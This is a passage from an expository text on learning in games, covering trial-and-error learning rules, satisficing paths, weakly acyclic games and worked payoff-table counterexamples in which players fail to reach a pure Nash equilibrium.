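Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, change the learning rule instead. They keep the four moods but make two decisions depend on payoffs:

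- A content player whose experiment pays more adopts the new action with a probability that rises with the size of the gain. The probability is ε^G, where G is smaller for larger gains.
- A discontent player settles with a probability that rises with its current payoff, whatever its old benchmark was. The probability is ε^F, where F is smaller for higher payoffs.

In a game with n players, G must lie between 0 and 1/2 and F between 0 and 1/(2n). Pradelski and Young compare the two kinds of search to how bees forage: they look near the last flower while the nectar is good and search widely when it isn't.

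They prove that in interdependent games with at least one pure equilibrium, the only stochastically stable states are the equilibria with the highest total payoff. Their example is a coordination game:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 40, 40 | 30, 10 |
| **B** | 10, 30 | 50, 50 |

Many learning rules favour (A, A) because a player loses 30 by deviating alone from it, but only 20 by deviating alone from (B, B). Here, leaving either equilibrium takes two experiments, so that difference doesn't matter and the outcome depends on where discontent players settle. Pradelski and Young set F to 0.1 minus a thousandth of the payoff, which gives 0.06 at (A, A) and 0.05 at (B, B). Two discontent players who draw (A, A) both settle there with probability ε^0.12, compared with ε^0.10 for (B, B).

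The second probability is larger for every ε below 1, but not by much. At an experimentation rate of 1%, the two are about 58% and 63%. For (B, B) to be ten times as likely, ε would have to be 10⁻⁵⁰. Even with the steepest F that the bounds allow, it would have to be about 10⁻⁸, and players would then stay at each equilibrium for roughly 10¹⁶ rounds. The theorem holds in the limit, but players with realistic experimentation rates would spend a lot of time at the worse equilibrium.

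The theorem also covers games without a pure equilibrium. The stochastically stable profiles are then those that do best on a weighted difference between the total payoff and the largest gain that any player could make by moving alone. Pradelski and Young illustrate this with the following game:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **B** | 24, 23 | 10, 20 |

(A, A) has the highest total, 60, but the column player could gain 10 by switching actions. (B, A) has a total of 47, and the most either player could gain by switching is 6. If the total and the possible gain have equal weight, (A, A) scores 50 and (B, A) scores 41. If the possible gain has more than 3.25 times the weight of the total, (B, A) scores higher. The shapes of F and G determine the weights.

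### The highest total, even outside equilibrium

The operator of a wind farm wants the most power in total and may not care whether the turbines' settings form an equilibrium. The turbines affect one another through the air behind them, in ways that engineers understand poorly. Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, designed a rule for problems like this in which each turbine needs to know only its own setting and output.

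The rule has only two moods, content and discontent, and payoffs must be at least 0 and below 1. In each round:

1. A content player repeats its benchmark action, or experiments with probability ε^c, where c is larger than the number of players. A discontent player picks any action at random.
2. If a content player's action and payoff both match its benchmarks, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise the player becomes content with the new action and payoff u as its benchmarks, with probability ε^(1−u). If it doesn't, it becomes discontent.

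Without the watchful mood, a single experiment is usually enough to make everyone discontent, whether or not play is at an equilibrium, so no profile is harder to leave than another. The players' long-run behaviour then depends only on where they tend to settle. They all settle on a given profile with probability ε^(n − W), where n is the number of players and W is the profile's total payoff. In interdependent games, the stochastically stable profiles are therefore exactly those with the highest total payoff.

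The prisoner's dilemma shows how this differs from the rules that select equilibria. In Marden, Young and Pao's version, each player gets 1/2 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2/3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

Players who follow Young's rule or Pradelski and Young's rule spend most of their time at (D, D), the only equilibrium, if they experiment rarely enough. With the two-mood rule, they spend most of their time at (C, C).

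Suppose ε is 0.001 and both players are content at (D, D). One of them tries C and gets 0, while the other gets 2/3. The experimenter settles for 0 with probability 0.001. The other player settles for 2/3 with probability 0.1, so nine times out of ten it becomes discontent even though its payoff has doubled. Once both are discontent, they draw actions at random. The probability that they both settle is 0.001 when they draw (C, C) and 0.0001 when they draw any other pair.

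So the players settle at (C, C) ten times as often as at any other cell, and they stay equally long wherever they settle. They therefore spend about 77% of the time at (C, C). At ε = 10⁻⁶ they spend about 97% of the time there, but each player then experiments less than once in 10¹² rounds.

The rule favours the highest total payoff, which doesn't always come from cooperation. If the payoffs were 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the total would be 0.8 at (C, C) and 0.9 when one player exploits the other, so the players would spend most of their time in one of the two exploitative cells. The result also depends on how the players' payoffs compare, so measuring one player's payoffs in different units can change it.

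Here interdependence matters even with two players. In the following game from Marden, Young and Pao, the column player cannot affect the row player:

| Cell | Row player's payoff | Column player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| (A, B) | 1/2 | 0 |
| (B, A) | 1/4 | 0 |
| (B, B) | 1/4 | 3/4 |

(B, B) has the highest total payoff, 1, but (A, A), with a total of 3/4, is stochastically stable. The row player settles more easily on A, which always gives it 1/2. The column player would gain if the row player moved to B, but it cannot make the row player discontent.

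### Letting fully satisfied players stop

In all these rules, players go on experimenting even when they cannot do better. Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025), in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, assume that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that players know this. They modify Pradelski and Young's rule so that a content player whose benchmark payoff is 1 stops experimenting. Such a player can still become watchful and then discontent if another player's move lowers its payoff.

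They also let the probability of adopting a successful experiment depend on both the old and the new payoff, instead of only on the gain. The designer can therefore make players accept a payoff of 1 at once, whatever their previous payoff. The probability that a discontent player settles is capped just below 1, so there is always some chance that the player keeps searching.

If the game is interdependent and some profile gives every player a payoff of 1, then at any fixed experimentation rate the players reach such a profile with probability 1 and stay there forever. This is the strongest of the three kinds of convergence from the first section. In the coordination game above, with payoffs scaled so that 50 becomes 1, the players would reach (B, B) and stay there. At an experimentation rate of 1%, this should take thousands of rounds. The original rule needs extremely rare experiments to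 favour (B, B) strongly.

If no profile gives every player a payoff of 1, the results resemble Pradelski and Young's. The players favour the equilibria with the highest total payoff or, if the game has no equilibrium, the profiles with the best compromise between total payoff and stability. The total payoff used in this selection is exactly the sum of payoffs only if F is linear.

F can now go up to F₀/n and G must be below G₀, where F₀ and G₀ add up to at most 1. The original bounds were tighter because they set both F₀ and G₀ to 1/2. A designer who keeps G close to 0 can make F almost twice as steep, which makes players more selective about where they settle. With F this steep, and without the rule that satisfied players stop, settling at (B, B) would be ten times as likely as settling at (A, A) when ε is about 10⁻⁴, whereas the old bounds would require an ε of 10⁻⁸ for the same ratio.

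Taupin and colleagues improve the two-mood rule in the same way. They also let a content player accept any rise in its payoff that it did not cause. This removes the odd behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma example, where a player became discontent after its payoff doubled.

When payoffs are random, a player can also mistake noise for a change in another player's action. Taupin and colleagues have all players hold their actions for a period of rounds and average their payoffs. Each player then sorts its average into bins of width δ and ignores any change of only one bin. The period has to grow as ε shrinks, because false alarms must stay rarer than experiments.

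With bins of width 0.05 and ε = 0.01, a general bound on averages of payoffs between 0 and 1 requires periods of 922 rounds. Halving the bin width makes the periods four times as long. The resulting equilibria are approximate, since a player might still gain up to three bin widths, here 0.15, by changing its action. Players must also be able to change one another's average payoffs by at least three bin widths, so wider bins shorten the periods but rule out games in which players affect one another only slightly.

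## A three-by-three game whose equilibrium cannot be reached

Under the trial-and-error rules, a content player still experiments now and then, but on a satisficing path a player who is best responding never moves. Suppose the players use only pure strategies and always know whether they are best responding. In some small games, two such players can still search forever without finding an equilibrium, even though one exists.

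### Three graphs of one game

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points joined by arrows. Take the cells of a payoff table as the points, and draw an arrow from one cell to another if play can go there in a single step. Different rules for moving then give different graphs:

- In the best-response graph, one unsatisfied player switches to a best response.
- In the better-response graph, one player switches to an action that pays it strictly more.
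- In the satisficing graph, any number of unsatisfied players switch at the same moment, each to any action it likes, while satisfied players stay put.

Each graph contains all the arrows of the one before. An unsatisfied player who moves to a best response earns strictly more, so the better-response graph includes that move. A player who can earn strictly more is by definition unsatisfied, so the satisficing graph includes that player's move too. Authors differ on whether players may make better responses at the same time. Here, one player moves at a time and must earn strictly more, as in *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Apt and Simon, 2012).

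Apt and Simon call a game BR-weakly acyclic if its best-response graph has a path from every cell to a pure equilibrium. A game is weakly acyclic if its better-response graph has such paths, and generalised weakly acyclic if its satisficing graph does. Each class contains the one before and is strictly larger. The game with a way out from the first section is weakly acyclic, although players who only ever best respond can circle in it forever. The next table is generalised weakly acyclic but not weakly acyclic.

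### A loss that leads to the prize

Each cell gives the two payoffs and then, in brackets, who is satisfied there.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 9, 9 (both) | 0, 0 (neither) | 0, 0 (neither) |
| **M** | 0, 0 (neither) | 2, 1 (row) | 1, 2 (column) |
| **B** | 0, 0 (neither) | 1, 2 (column) | 2, 1 (row) |

(T, L) is the only pure equilibrium. It is strict, and it pays each player more than four times as much as any other cell. The four bottom-right cells form the discoordination game again, with payoffs of 2 and 1 in place of 1 and 0.

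Players who start in one of these cells and make only improving moves cycle through all four forever, as in that game. Apt and Simon study schedulers, which are rules that pick the player who moves next, but the choice of scheduler makes no difference here because only one player in each cell can gain by moving.

The satisficing graph does have a way out. At (M, C) the column player is unsatisfied, so it may switch to L, even though this cuts its payoff from 1 to 0. At (M, L) both players are unsatisfied, because the row player could get 9 from T and the column player could get 2 from R, so each may play any action next. If the row player moves to T while the column player stays on L, they reach (T, L), and neither ever moves again.

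The column player has no reason to favor L and reaches it only by trying every action. Suppose each unsatisfied player draws its next action uniformly from all three, including its current one. From the cycle, each revision moves play to a cell outside it with probability 1/3. Outside the cycle both players are unsatisfied, so their next joint draw lands on (T, L) with probability 1/9 and returns them to the cycle with probability 4/9. Starting in the cycle, they need 24 revisions on average to reach (T, L), and the chance that they have not reached it after 100 is about 1%.

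The satisficing rule allows more moves than best response or better response. This table's satisficing graph has 40 arrows, compared with 16 in its better-response graph and 12 in its best-response graph.

### A table with no way in

In the next table, every payoff is 1 or 0, which could stand for success and failure. Each cell also shows which player is satisfied there.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
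| **T** | 1, 1 (both) | 0, 1 (column) | 0, 1 (column) |
| **M** | 1, 0 (row) | 1, 0 (row) | 0, 1 (column) |
| **B** | 1, 0 (row) | 0, 1 (column) | 1, 0 (row) |

(T, L) is again the only pure equilibrium, and it is the only cell in which both players succeed. In every other cell, exactly one player is satisfied, so only the other may move. An arrow into (T, L) would therefore have to start from a cell that differs from it in one player's action. At (T, C) and (T, R), the column player would have to move to L, but the column player is satisfied. At (M, L) and (B, L), the row player would have to move to T, but the row player is satisfied. No arrow enters (T, L), so play ends there only if it starts there, which happens with probability 1/9 when the starting cell is drawn uniformly at random.

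Play that starts in any of the other eight cells moves among all eight forever. If unsatisfied players draw uniformly, play spends two thirds of the time in the four cells at the bottom right and one third in the four cells next to the equilibrium. Each player succeeds in half the rounds, whereas both would always succeed at (T, L). In each of the four cells next to the equilibrium, one player could reach it by switching actions, but that player is satisfied and so doesn't switch.

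In this table, a player is satisfied exactly when it gets 1. The best-response test is therefore equivalent to an aspiration level of 1, and a player can follow the rule knowing only whether it has just succeeded. Telling players what their other actions would earn wouldn't change their moves.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, had already used this table, with the actions renamed, to show a limit on what players who remember only one round can learn. The three-by-three game from the previous section, in which simple experimentation failed, has different payoffs, but the same players are satisfied in each corresponding cell. It therefore has the same satisficing graph, and no path from another cell leads to its equilibrium either.

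The barrier exists only when players are restricted to pure actions. Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that if players may randomise, some satisficing path leads to equilibrium from every starting point in every finite game.

### The part that ties play

In the game with payoffs of 9, when the column player moves to L, the row player earns 0 where it could earn 9, so it starts to move. In the game of ones and zeros, the same move by the column player gives the row player 1 whatever it is doing. T would also give it 1, so the rule has it stay.

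Indifference can thus keep a player from reaching an equilibrium as effectively as a loss could. Play stays at the equilibrium once there because neither player can do better by switching actions alone. But each player can do equally well with another action, and a player already using that action has no reason to switch back.

(T, L) is the best cell in the table for both players, so a designer who wanted both devices to succeed would count missing it as a failure. Some would say it is no great failure, because careful players should avoid weakly dominated actions and (T, L) is therefore a poor prediction. M weakly dominates T because it gives the row player at least as high a payoff whatever the column player does, and a higher one if the column player chooses C. In the same way, C weakly dominates L.

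A small change in one payoff removes the trap. If the row player's payoff at (T, L) rises from 1 to 1.01, with all other payoffs unchanged, the row player becomes unsatisfied at (M, L) and (B, L), and the players can reach (T, L). From (M, C), the column player moves to L and the row player then moves to T. From (T, C), the row player has to move to M first. With uniform draws, the players reach (T, L) with probability 1 from every cell, after an average of 57 to 66 revisions, depending on the starting cell.

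Suppose instead that every payoff in the table changes by a tiny random amount. The row player's three payoffs against L are then almost equal, and T gives the highest with probability 1/3. L is likewise the column player's best reply to T with probability 1/3. So with probability 1/9, (T, L) is still an equilibrium, now a strict one that the players can reach. Otherwise the table has no pure equilibrium. In a two-player game, a pure equilibrium can be unreachable only when payoffs tie exactly.

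Such ties occur in practice. For example, a radio that records only whether its signal got through has two possible payoffs, so any game between such radios has many ties.

### When random search is sure to succeed

The search in these examples is a Markov chain on the cells of the table. At each revision, every satisfied player keeps its action, and every unsatisfied player independently draws its next action uniformly from all its actions. This chain ends at a pure equilibrium with probability 1 from every starting cell if and only if the game is generalised weakly acyclic.

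The pure equilibria are the only cells the chain can never leave, because at every other cell at least one player is unsatisfied and has a positive chance of changing its action.

Suppose first that the game is generalised weakly acyclic, so that each cell has a satisficing path to a pure equilibrium. Choose a shortest such path from each cell. Because the table has finitely many cells, the longest chosen path has some number of steps τ, and the chain follows each chosen path with probability at least some ρ > 0. From any cell, play therefore reaches an equilibrium within τ revisions with probability at least ρ. The probability that it has not reached one after mτ revisions is at most (1 − ρ)^m, which tends to zero as m grows.

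In the game with the payoffs of 9, τ is 2. The least likely path starts in the cycle, where one player has to draw the right action (probability 1/3) and then both have to (1/9), so ρ is 1/27. The chance that the players are still searching after 100 revisions is therefore at most (26/27)⁵⁰, or about 15%. The true chance is about 1%, much lower than the bound because the proof counts only one of the many routes to equilibrium.

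If the game is not generalised weakly acyclic, there is some cell from which no satisficing path leads to a pure equilibrium. The chain moves only along the arrows of the satisficing graph, so if it starts in that cell it never reaches a pure equilibrium.

This argument also works without uniform draws, as long as an unsatisfied player gives every action, including its current one, some fixed positive probability. It doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will find if there are several.

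### A test for two players

A two-player game is generalised weakly acyclic if it has a pure equilibrium that is strict for at least one player, so there is no need to check every cell of a large table for a path. An equilibrium is strict for a player if that player's equilibrium action is the only best response to the other player's. The other player may be indifferent.

Say that the equilibrium is strict for the row player. Away from equilibrium, there are three possible situations:

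1. **Both players are unsatisfied.** They can switch to the equilibrium in one step.
2. **Only the column player is unsatisfied.** It switches to its equilibrium action. If the row player is already on its own equilibrium action, they have arrived. If not, the row player is now unsatisfied, because its equilibrium action is its only best response, so it switches to that action while the column player stays.
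3. **Only the row player is unsatisfied.** If nothing the row player could do would make the column player unsatisfied, the row player switches to a best response, and both are satisfied. (This may be a different equilibrium.) Otherwise the row player switches to an action that does make the column player unsatisfied, and the players are then either at an equilibrium's doorstep with both free to move, or in the situation where only the column player is unsatisfied.

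The game of ones and zeros fails when the column player moves to L and the row player, playing M, stays satisfied.

The path never needs more than three steps, which gives a rough upper bound on the average search time. With k actions per player and uniform draws, the players reach an equilibrium within three revisions with probability at least 1/k⁴, so the average search takes at most 3k⁴ revisions, or 30,000 for ten actions each. The bound is loose, since it is 243 revisions for the game with the payoffs of 9, where the average search from the cycle takes 24.

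Hart and Mas-Colell had proved a special case for the same random process. They assumed that every best response in the table is unique, which makes every pure equilibrium strict for both players. Under this assumption, either player can go first, and two steps are always enough.

In those games the satisficing graph leads to equilibrium from everywhere as soon as a pure equilibrium exists. The smaller graphs are less reliable, and they differ widely. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) considers two-player games that have a pure equilibrium and no ties between a player's actions. As the number of actions grows, the share of these games in which best responses lead from every other cell to every pure equilibrium goes to zero. The paper contrasts this with a 2021 result by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza that the share that are weakly acyclic goes to 1. So in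 a large random game, players mostly benefit from being able to make improvements that aren't the best ones. Being able to accept a loss, which lets players reach equilibrium in the game with the payoffs of 9, matters for games with a particular structure.

The test is sufficient but not necessary. If every payoff in a table is 5, every cell is an equilibrium, none is strict for any player, and the table passes trivially.

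Symmetric games, in which swapping the players' actions swaps their payoffs, are a more useful exception. If such a game has a pure equilibrium, it is generalised weakly acyclic, however many ties it has. In the two-player case, if only one player is unsatisfied, it can copy the other's action. Both players are then in identical positions, so either both are satisfied, which is an equilibrium, or both are unsatisfied and can jump to one. This argument does not apply to the game of ones and zeros because its players have opposed interests. In the four bottom-right cells, the row player succeeds at (M, C) and (B, R), and the column player succeeds at the other two.

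### One disliked action is not enough

The test requires *every* other action to be worse for the row player at the equilibrium. The following table, which again lists the satisfied players, shows that one worse action is not enough.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 (both) | 0, 1 (column) | 0, 1 (column) | 0, 1 (column) |
| **B** | 0, 0 (neither) | 0, 1 (column) | 0, 1 (column) | 0, 1 (column) |
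| **C** | 1, 0 (row) | 1, 0 (row) | 0, 1 (column) | 1, 0 (row) |
| **D** | 1, 0 (row) | 0, 1 (column) | 1, 0 (row) | 0, 1 (column) |

The only pure equilibrium is (A, a), where the row player would lose by switching to B but not by switching to C or D. Without row B and column d, the table is the game of ones and zeros with the actions renamed. Column d is identical to column b.

The only new route to the equilibrium (A, a) starts at (B, a), where both players get 0, are unsatisfied and can jump there. No other cell has an arrow to the equilibrium. But no arrow leads into (B, a). Outside that cell, the column player is unsatisfied, and so might move to a, only when the row player is on C or D. If it does move to a, C and D each give the row player 1, and the row player stays put. If the row player goes to B while the column player is on b, c or d, the column player gets 1 and stays where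 it is. Play could enter (B, a) only if the row player moved to B at the same time as the column player moved to a, and this never happens.

So play can reach the equilibrium from only two of the sixteen cells, counting the equilibrium itself. From (B, a), a joint draw takes the players to the equilibrium (A, a) with probability 1/16 and leaves them at (B, a) with probability 1/16. Otherwise it takes them to one of the other fourteen cells, and they never leave that group. They therefore end at the equilibrium with probability 1/15, the same as from a uniformly random start.

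If the row player disliked C and D too, it would become unsatisfied whenever the column player moved to a, and the proof above would apply.

### If satisfied players sometimes move

Letting satisfied players move occasionally does little on its own to solve this problem. In the game of ones and zeros, suppose that at each revision a satisfied player also redraws its action uniformly, but only with a small probability ε, and keeps the action it drew until it next redraws.

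From any cell other than (T, L), the players reach the equilibrium if the satisfied player redraws and picks its equilibrium action, with probability ε/3, and the unsatisfied player picks its own, with probability 1/3. The probability of reaching it is therefore ε/9 per revision. A random redraw by either player can also end play at (T, L). Two of the three actions a player might pick lead away, so the chance of leaving is about 4ε/3. A row player who moves from T to M still gets 1 and has no reason to go back.

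Leaving the equilibrium is twelve times as likely as arriving, so play is there only about one thirteenth of the time. This is true however small ε is, because both rates shrink in proportion. If players started at random and never moved when satisfied, they would be at the equilibrium with a slightly higher probability, 1/9.

The moods in trial-and-error learning avoid this because a content player keeps a new action only if it gives a strictly higher payoff. A row player at (T, L) who tries M gets 1, which is no improvement, and returns to T. The ties that kept players from reaching the equilibrium therefore help keep them there, and it takes two experiments close together to dislodge them. Before play reaches equilibrium, a discontent player keeps drawing actions at random for a while even if its latest action is a best response, which a satisfied player on a satisficing path may not do.

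Young's two-player theorem requires only that a game have a pure equilibrium, so it applies here. This game also meets the interdependence condition of his general theorem, since from every cell each player can change the other's payoff. Players who follow his rule and experiment rarely enough play (T, L) most of the time.

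## A three-player game that fails despite strict equilibria

If a two-player game has a pure equilibrium that is strict for at least one player, then a satisficing path leads from every cell to some pure equilibrium. With three players, this can fail even if the game has a pure equilibrium that is strict for all of them.

### Induced subgames

Satisfied players on a satisficing path keep their actions, so for the time being the unsatisfied players play a smaller game among themselves. Yongacoglu and colleagues call this an induced subgame. Some players' actions are fixed, and the rest play with the payoffs they would get in the full game. Fixing one player of three leaves a two-player game. Fixing two leaves one player with a list of payoffs, and the pure equilibria are that player's best responses. The full game also counts as an induced subgame, so a game with three players and three actions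 each has 37 of them: the game itself, 9 two-player games and 27 single-player games.

In an earlier version of their paper, Yongacoglu and colleagues conjectured that a game is generalised weakly acyclic if every induced subgame has a strict pure equilibrium. The current version contains a counterexample. Player 1 chooses the row, player 2 the column and player 3 one of the three tables. The players listed in a cell get 1 each and the others get 0, except at (B, L, X), where all three get 9.

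| X | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | nobody | nobody | 1 and 2 |
| **M** | nobody | 1 and 2 | nobody |
| **B** | all three (9 each) | nobody | nobody |

| Y | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | nobody | nobody | 1 and 2 |
| **M** | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| **B** | nobody | nobody | 2 and 3 |

| Z | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| **M** | nobody | 1 and 2 | nobody |
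| **B** | nobody | 2 and 3 | nobody |

A player gets more than 0 exactly when it is best responding. All three players best respond only at (B, L, X), so it is the only pure equilibrium. Exactly two players are satisfied in twelve of the other cells, and no player is satisfied in the remaining fourteen.

Each player has exactly one best response to any choices by the other two, so every pure equilibrium of every subgame is strict. Each two-player table has at least one pure equilibrium. For example, if player 3 is fixed at Y, (T, R) is an equilibrium for players 1 and 2.

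### Round the cycle

From a cell where nobody is satisfied, all three players may move at once and can jump straight to (B, L, X), but from a cell where two players are satisfied, play can never reach it. Suppose play starts at (M, C, Y) and each unsatisfied player moves to its best response.

| Profile | Payoffs | Unsatisfied player | Its move |
|---|---|---|---|
| (M, C, Y) | 1, 0, 1 | Player 2 | C to R |
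| (M, R, Y) | 0, 1, 1 | Player 1 | M to T |
| (T, R, Y) | 1, 1, 0 | Player 3 | Y to Z |
| (T, R, Z) | 1, 0, 1 | Player 2 | R to C |
| (T, C, Z) | 0, 1, 1 | Player 1 | T to M |
| (M, C, Z) | 1, 1, 0 | Player 3 | Z to Y |

The last move returns play to (M, C, Y). At each step, the unsatisfied player can become satisfied only by making exactly one other player unsatisfied, so one player is always looking for a better action while the other two repeat theirs.

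The unsatisfied player doesn't have to choose its best response. It could also try its one other action, which in all six rows of the table is the action it plays in the equilibrium. At (M, C, Z), for instance, player 3 can move to X. It still gets 0, and players 1 and 2 still get 1 each, so they stay where they are. Player 3 can then only go back to Z or on to Y.

Six cells like (M, C, X) branch off the cycle in this way. Together with the six cells on the cycle, they make up all twelve cells with two satisfied players. No arrow of the satisficing graph leads out of these twelve cells. If the unsatisfied player draws its action uniformly, a full trip around the cycle takes 18 revisions on average. Each player succeeds in two thirds of the rounds and so has an average payoff of 2/3, compared with 9 at the equilibrium. Players who start in a random cell reach the equilibrium with probability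 1/13.

### Two players who keep each other satisfied

The two-player proof works because, once one player plays its part of a strict equilibrium, the other either plays its own part too or is unsatisfied and free to switch to it.

Strictness only guarantees that a player who deviates from the equilibrium alone earns less. With three players, two can be away from it together, each best responding to the other. When player 3 moves to X, (M, C) is a strict equilibrium of the resulting two-player game between players 1 and 2. That game has three pure equilibria, (B, L), (M, C) and (T, R), and two of them are dead ends. The same happens when player 1 moves to B or player 2 moves to L. The other six two-player games have one equilibrium each.

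The game of ones and zeros failed because of ties, and a tiny change to one payoff opened a path to equilibrium. In this game, every best response beats the alternatives by at least 1. Changing each payoff by less than 0.5 therefore leaves every best response unchanged, and the trap remains. Raising the payoff at (B, L, X) from 9 to 9 million doesn't help, because players in the trap never receive it.

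Occasional moves by satisfied players don't help much either. Suppose they redraw uniformly with a small probability, as in the variation on the game of ones and zeros. A single such move from the equilibrium leaves all three players unsatisfied, and twelve times out of thirteen they end up in the trap. A single move can also take them from the trap to a cell where all three are unsatisfied, but only one of these escapes in thirteen ends at the equilibrium. If such moves are rare, play is at (B, L, X) about one round in 28, less than the 1/13 chance of ending there from a random start when satisfied players never move.

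### Conditions that rule out the trap

Since extra equilibria in the subgames cause the failure, one remedy is to forbid them. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that a game is generalised weakly acyclic if every induced subgame has exactly one pure equilibrium and that equilibrium is strict. The proof adds players one at a time. Suppose that player 3 is satisfied and the other two aren't both satisfied. Player 3 keeps its action while the others move to the equilibrium of their subgame, which the two-player result allows. If player 3 is still satisfied, all three are at an equilibrium. If not, it switches to its action in the full game's equilibrium, and the others move to the only equilibrium of their new subgame, which is their part of the full game's equilibrium. The same argument then extends the result from three players to four, and so on.

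Fabrikant and colleagues proved a similar theorem, that if every subgame has a unique pure equilibrium, the game is weakly acyclic, meaning that best responses can lead to equilibrium from any starting point. Their subgames can limit each player to any subset of its actions, whereas an induced subgame leaves a player either all of its actions or just one. In the two-player game with payoffs of 9, every induced subgame has a unique strict equilibrium, so the theorem on induced subgames applies. But limiting the players to M, B, C and R gives the discoordination game, so Fabrikant and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply.

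Their theorem also fails if subgames can have several pure equilibria. They remark that, contrary to intuition, extra equilibria need not make it harder for play to get stuck.

Requiring uniqueness in every induced subgame is more than necessary, because most of those subgames lie far from the equilibrium the players are heading for. Yongacoglu and colleagues give three weaker conditions, here from the most demanding to the least:

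- **Condition 2.** The game has a target equilibrium such that, whichever players are fixed at their parts of it, the only pure equilibrium for the rest is their own parts of it. This includes the case where nobody is fixed, so the target is the game's only pure equilibrium.
- **Condition 1.** The game has a target equilibrium such that, if some players are fixed at their parts of it and the rest are at any equilibrium of the resulting subgame, the whole profile is an equilibrium of the full game.
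- **Condition 0.** Every starting profile has a target equilibrium, which may depend on the start. Take any group of players who are satisfied at the start, leave them on their starting actions and put everyone else on the target. If nobody in the group could then gain by changing its action, nobody outside the group could either.

Condition 2 implies Condition 1, which implies Condition 0, and neither converse is true. A simple two-player game meets Condition 1 but not Condition 2: the row player gets 1 whatever happens, and the column player always does better with its left action. Both cells in the left column are equilibria, so the target isn't unique, but ending up at the "wrong" one does no harm.

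The easiest version to check is a corollary whose condition is weaker than Condition 2 but stronger than Condition 1. The game must have a strict equilibrium such that, whenever some but not all players are fixed at their equilibrium actions, the remaining players have exactly one pure equilibrium among themselves. The full game may have other equilibria. The stag hunt meets this condition, but it fails Condition 2 because it has two pure equilibria.

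The corollary works because, whenever play is not at an equilibrium, at least one player who is not yet playing its part of the target equilibrium is unsatisfied. Otherwise, those players would be at a second equilibrium of their subgame. The unsatisfied player can then move to its part, and with n players at most n such moves are needed.

Checking the corollary for a three-player game means confirming that the equilibrium is strict and then examining three two-player tables. In the counterexample, the table for X fails. For ten players with two actions each, the corollary requires checking 1,022 subgames, while the condition on every induced subgame requires 58,025.

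### Why Condition 0 is enough

The proof that Condition 0 makes a game generalised weakly acyclic is a procedure for building a path:

1. Note which players are satisfied at the start, and pick the target equilibrium that Condition 0 provides for this start.
2. Move every unsatisfied player to its part of the target. The satisfied players keep their starting actions.
3. If this has made any of them unsatisfied, move those players to their parts of the target too. Players who have already moved stay where they are, whether or not they are satisfied.
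4. Repeat step 3 until nobody who is still on a starting action is unsatisfied.

Every repetition removes at least one player from the group that has not moved, so the procedure takes at most as many steps as there are players. When it stops, either everyone is on the target, or the players who never moved are all satisfied and the others are on the target. In the second case, the players who never moved are at an equilibrium of their subgame, so by Condition 0 the whole profile is an equilibrium.

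Yongacoglu and colleagues give the example of a game in which all players get the same payoff, equal to the size of the largest group choosing the same action. Suppose five friends choose between two cafés, with three at the first and two at the second. The three are satisfied, because if one of them switched, the largest group would still have three people. The two are not, because if either switched, the largest group would grow to four. If the target is for everyone to be at the first café, both move there and all five are at an equilibrium.

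If the target were the second café, the procedure would stop at once: the two are already there, and the three have no reason to leave. A single target therefore cannot serve every start, and the game fails Condition 1. It meets Condition 0 because the target can be whichever café is most popular. (If two cafés tie for the largest group, all five friends are unsatisfied and can go anywhere.)

### Sufficient but not necessary

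Players can sometimes reach equilibrium in games that meet none of these conditions. For example, if player 1 gets 2 instead of 0 at (B, C, X) in the three-player game, the procedure reaches equilibrium from (M, C, Z). Player 3 moves to X, which makes player 1 unsatisfied, since it would get 2 instead of 1 by playing B. Player 1 moves to B, which makes player 2 unsatisfied, since it would get 9 instead of 0 by playing L. Player 2 then moves to L, and play is at the equilibrium (B, L, X).

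From (T, R, Y) the procedure still fails, because players 1 and 2 remain satisfied at (T, R) when player 3 moves to X. The changed game therefore doesn't meet Condition 0. But the players can continue round the cycle to (M, C, Z) and leave it there, so the game is generalised weakly acyclic. The shortest path from (M, C, Y) has eight steps, whereas the procedure would need three in a game that met the condition.

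Yongacoglu and colleagues give no simple condition that is both necessary and sufficient. The exact test is still to check whether every cell in the satisficing graph has a path to an equilibrium.

Traps that survive small changes in the payoffs are nevertheless uncommon in random games. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* considers games that have a pure equilibrium and no ties. As the number of actions grows, the share of these games with a non-equilibrium cell from which no best-response path leads to a pure equilibrium tends to about 1.3% for three players and about 0.002% for four. Any game with a trap like the one above belongs to this share, because every best-response path is also a satisficing path. The figures are therefore upper limits on how often such traps occur when players have many actions. They don't apply to games with only three actions per player,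 or to designed games.

The trap also depends on the players having separate actions with nothing in between. In *Grouped Satisficing Paths in Pure Strategy Games*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider games in which each player chooses from a continuous range, such as a price between 0 and 10. They prove that if every induced subgame has an equilibrium, there is a satisficing path from every start. The equilibria need not be unique or strict. Each player's set of strategies must be convex (it contains every point between any two of its members) and compact, which for a range of prices means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints. Payoffs must be continuous, and when one player moves along a straight line, the payoffs on any short stretch of it must determine the payoffs on the rest, as they do for a polynomial.

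This smoothness rules out the kind of support that players 1 and 2 gave each other. If a player is best responding at every profile in some small open region, it is best responding at every profile in the game. In a table, a player can be satisfied in three neighbouring cells and unsatisfied in the next.

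## Randomised strategies: why a path to equilibrium always exists

Players who may randomise can escape the traps described in the last two sections. In *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that every finite game has a satisficing path from any mixed strategy profile to a Nash equilibrium. With n players, the path needs at most n moves, and any number of unsatisfied players can change strategies at the same time in each move.

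Two players sometimes need both of their moves to reach equilibrium. At (A, a) in the discoordination game, only the column player may change strategy, so the row player stays on A, although its equilibrium strategy is to mix fifty-fifty.

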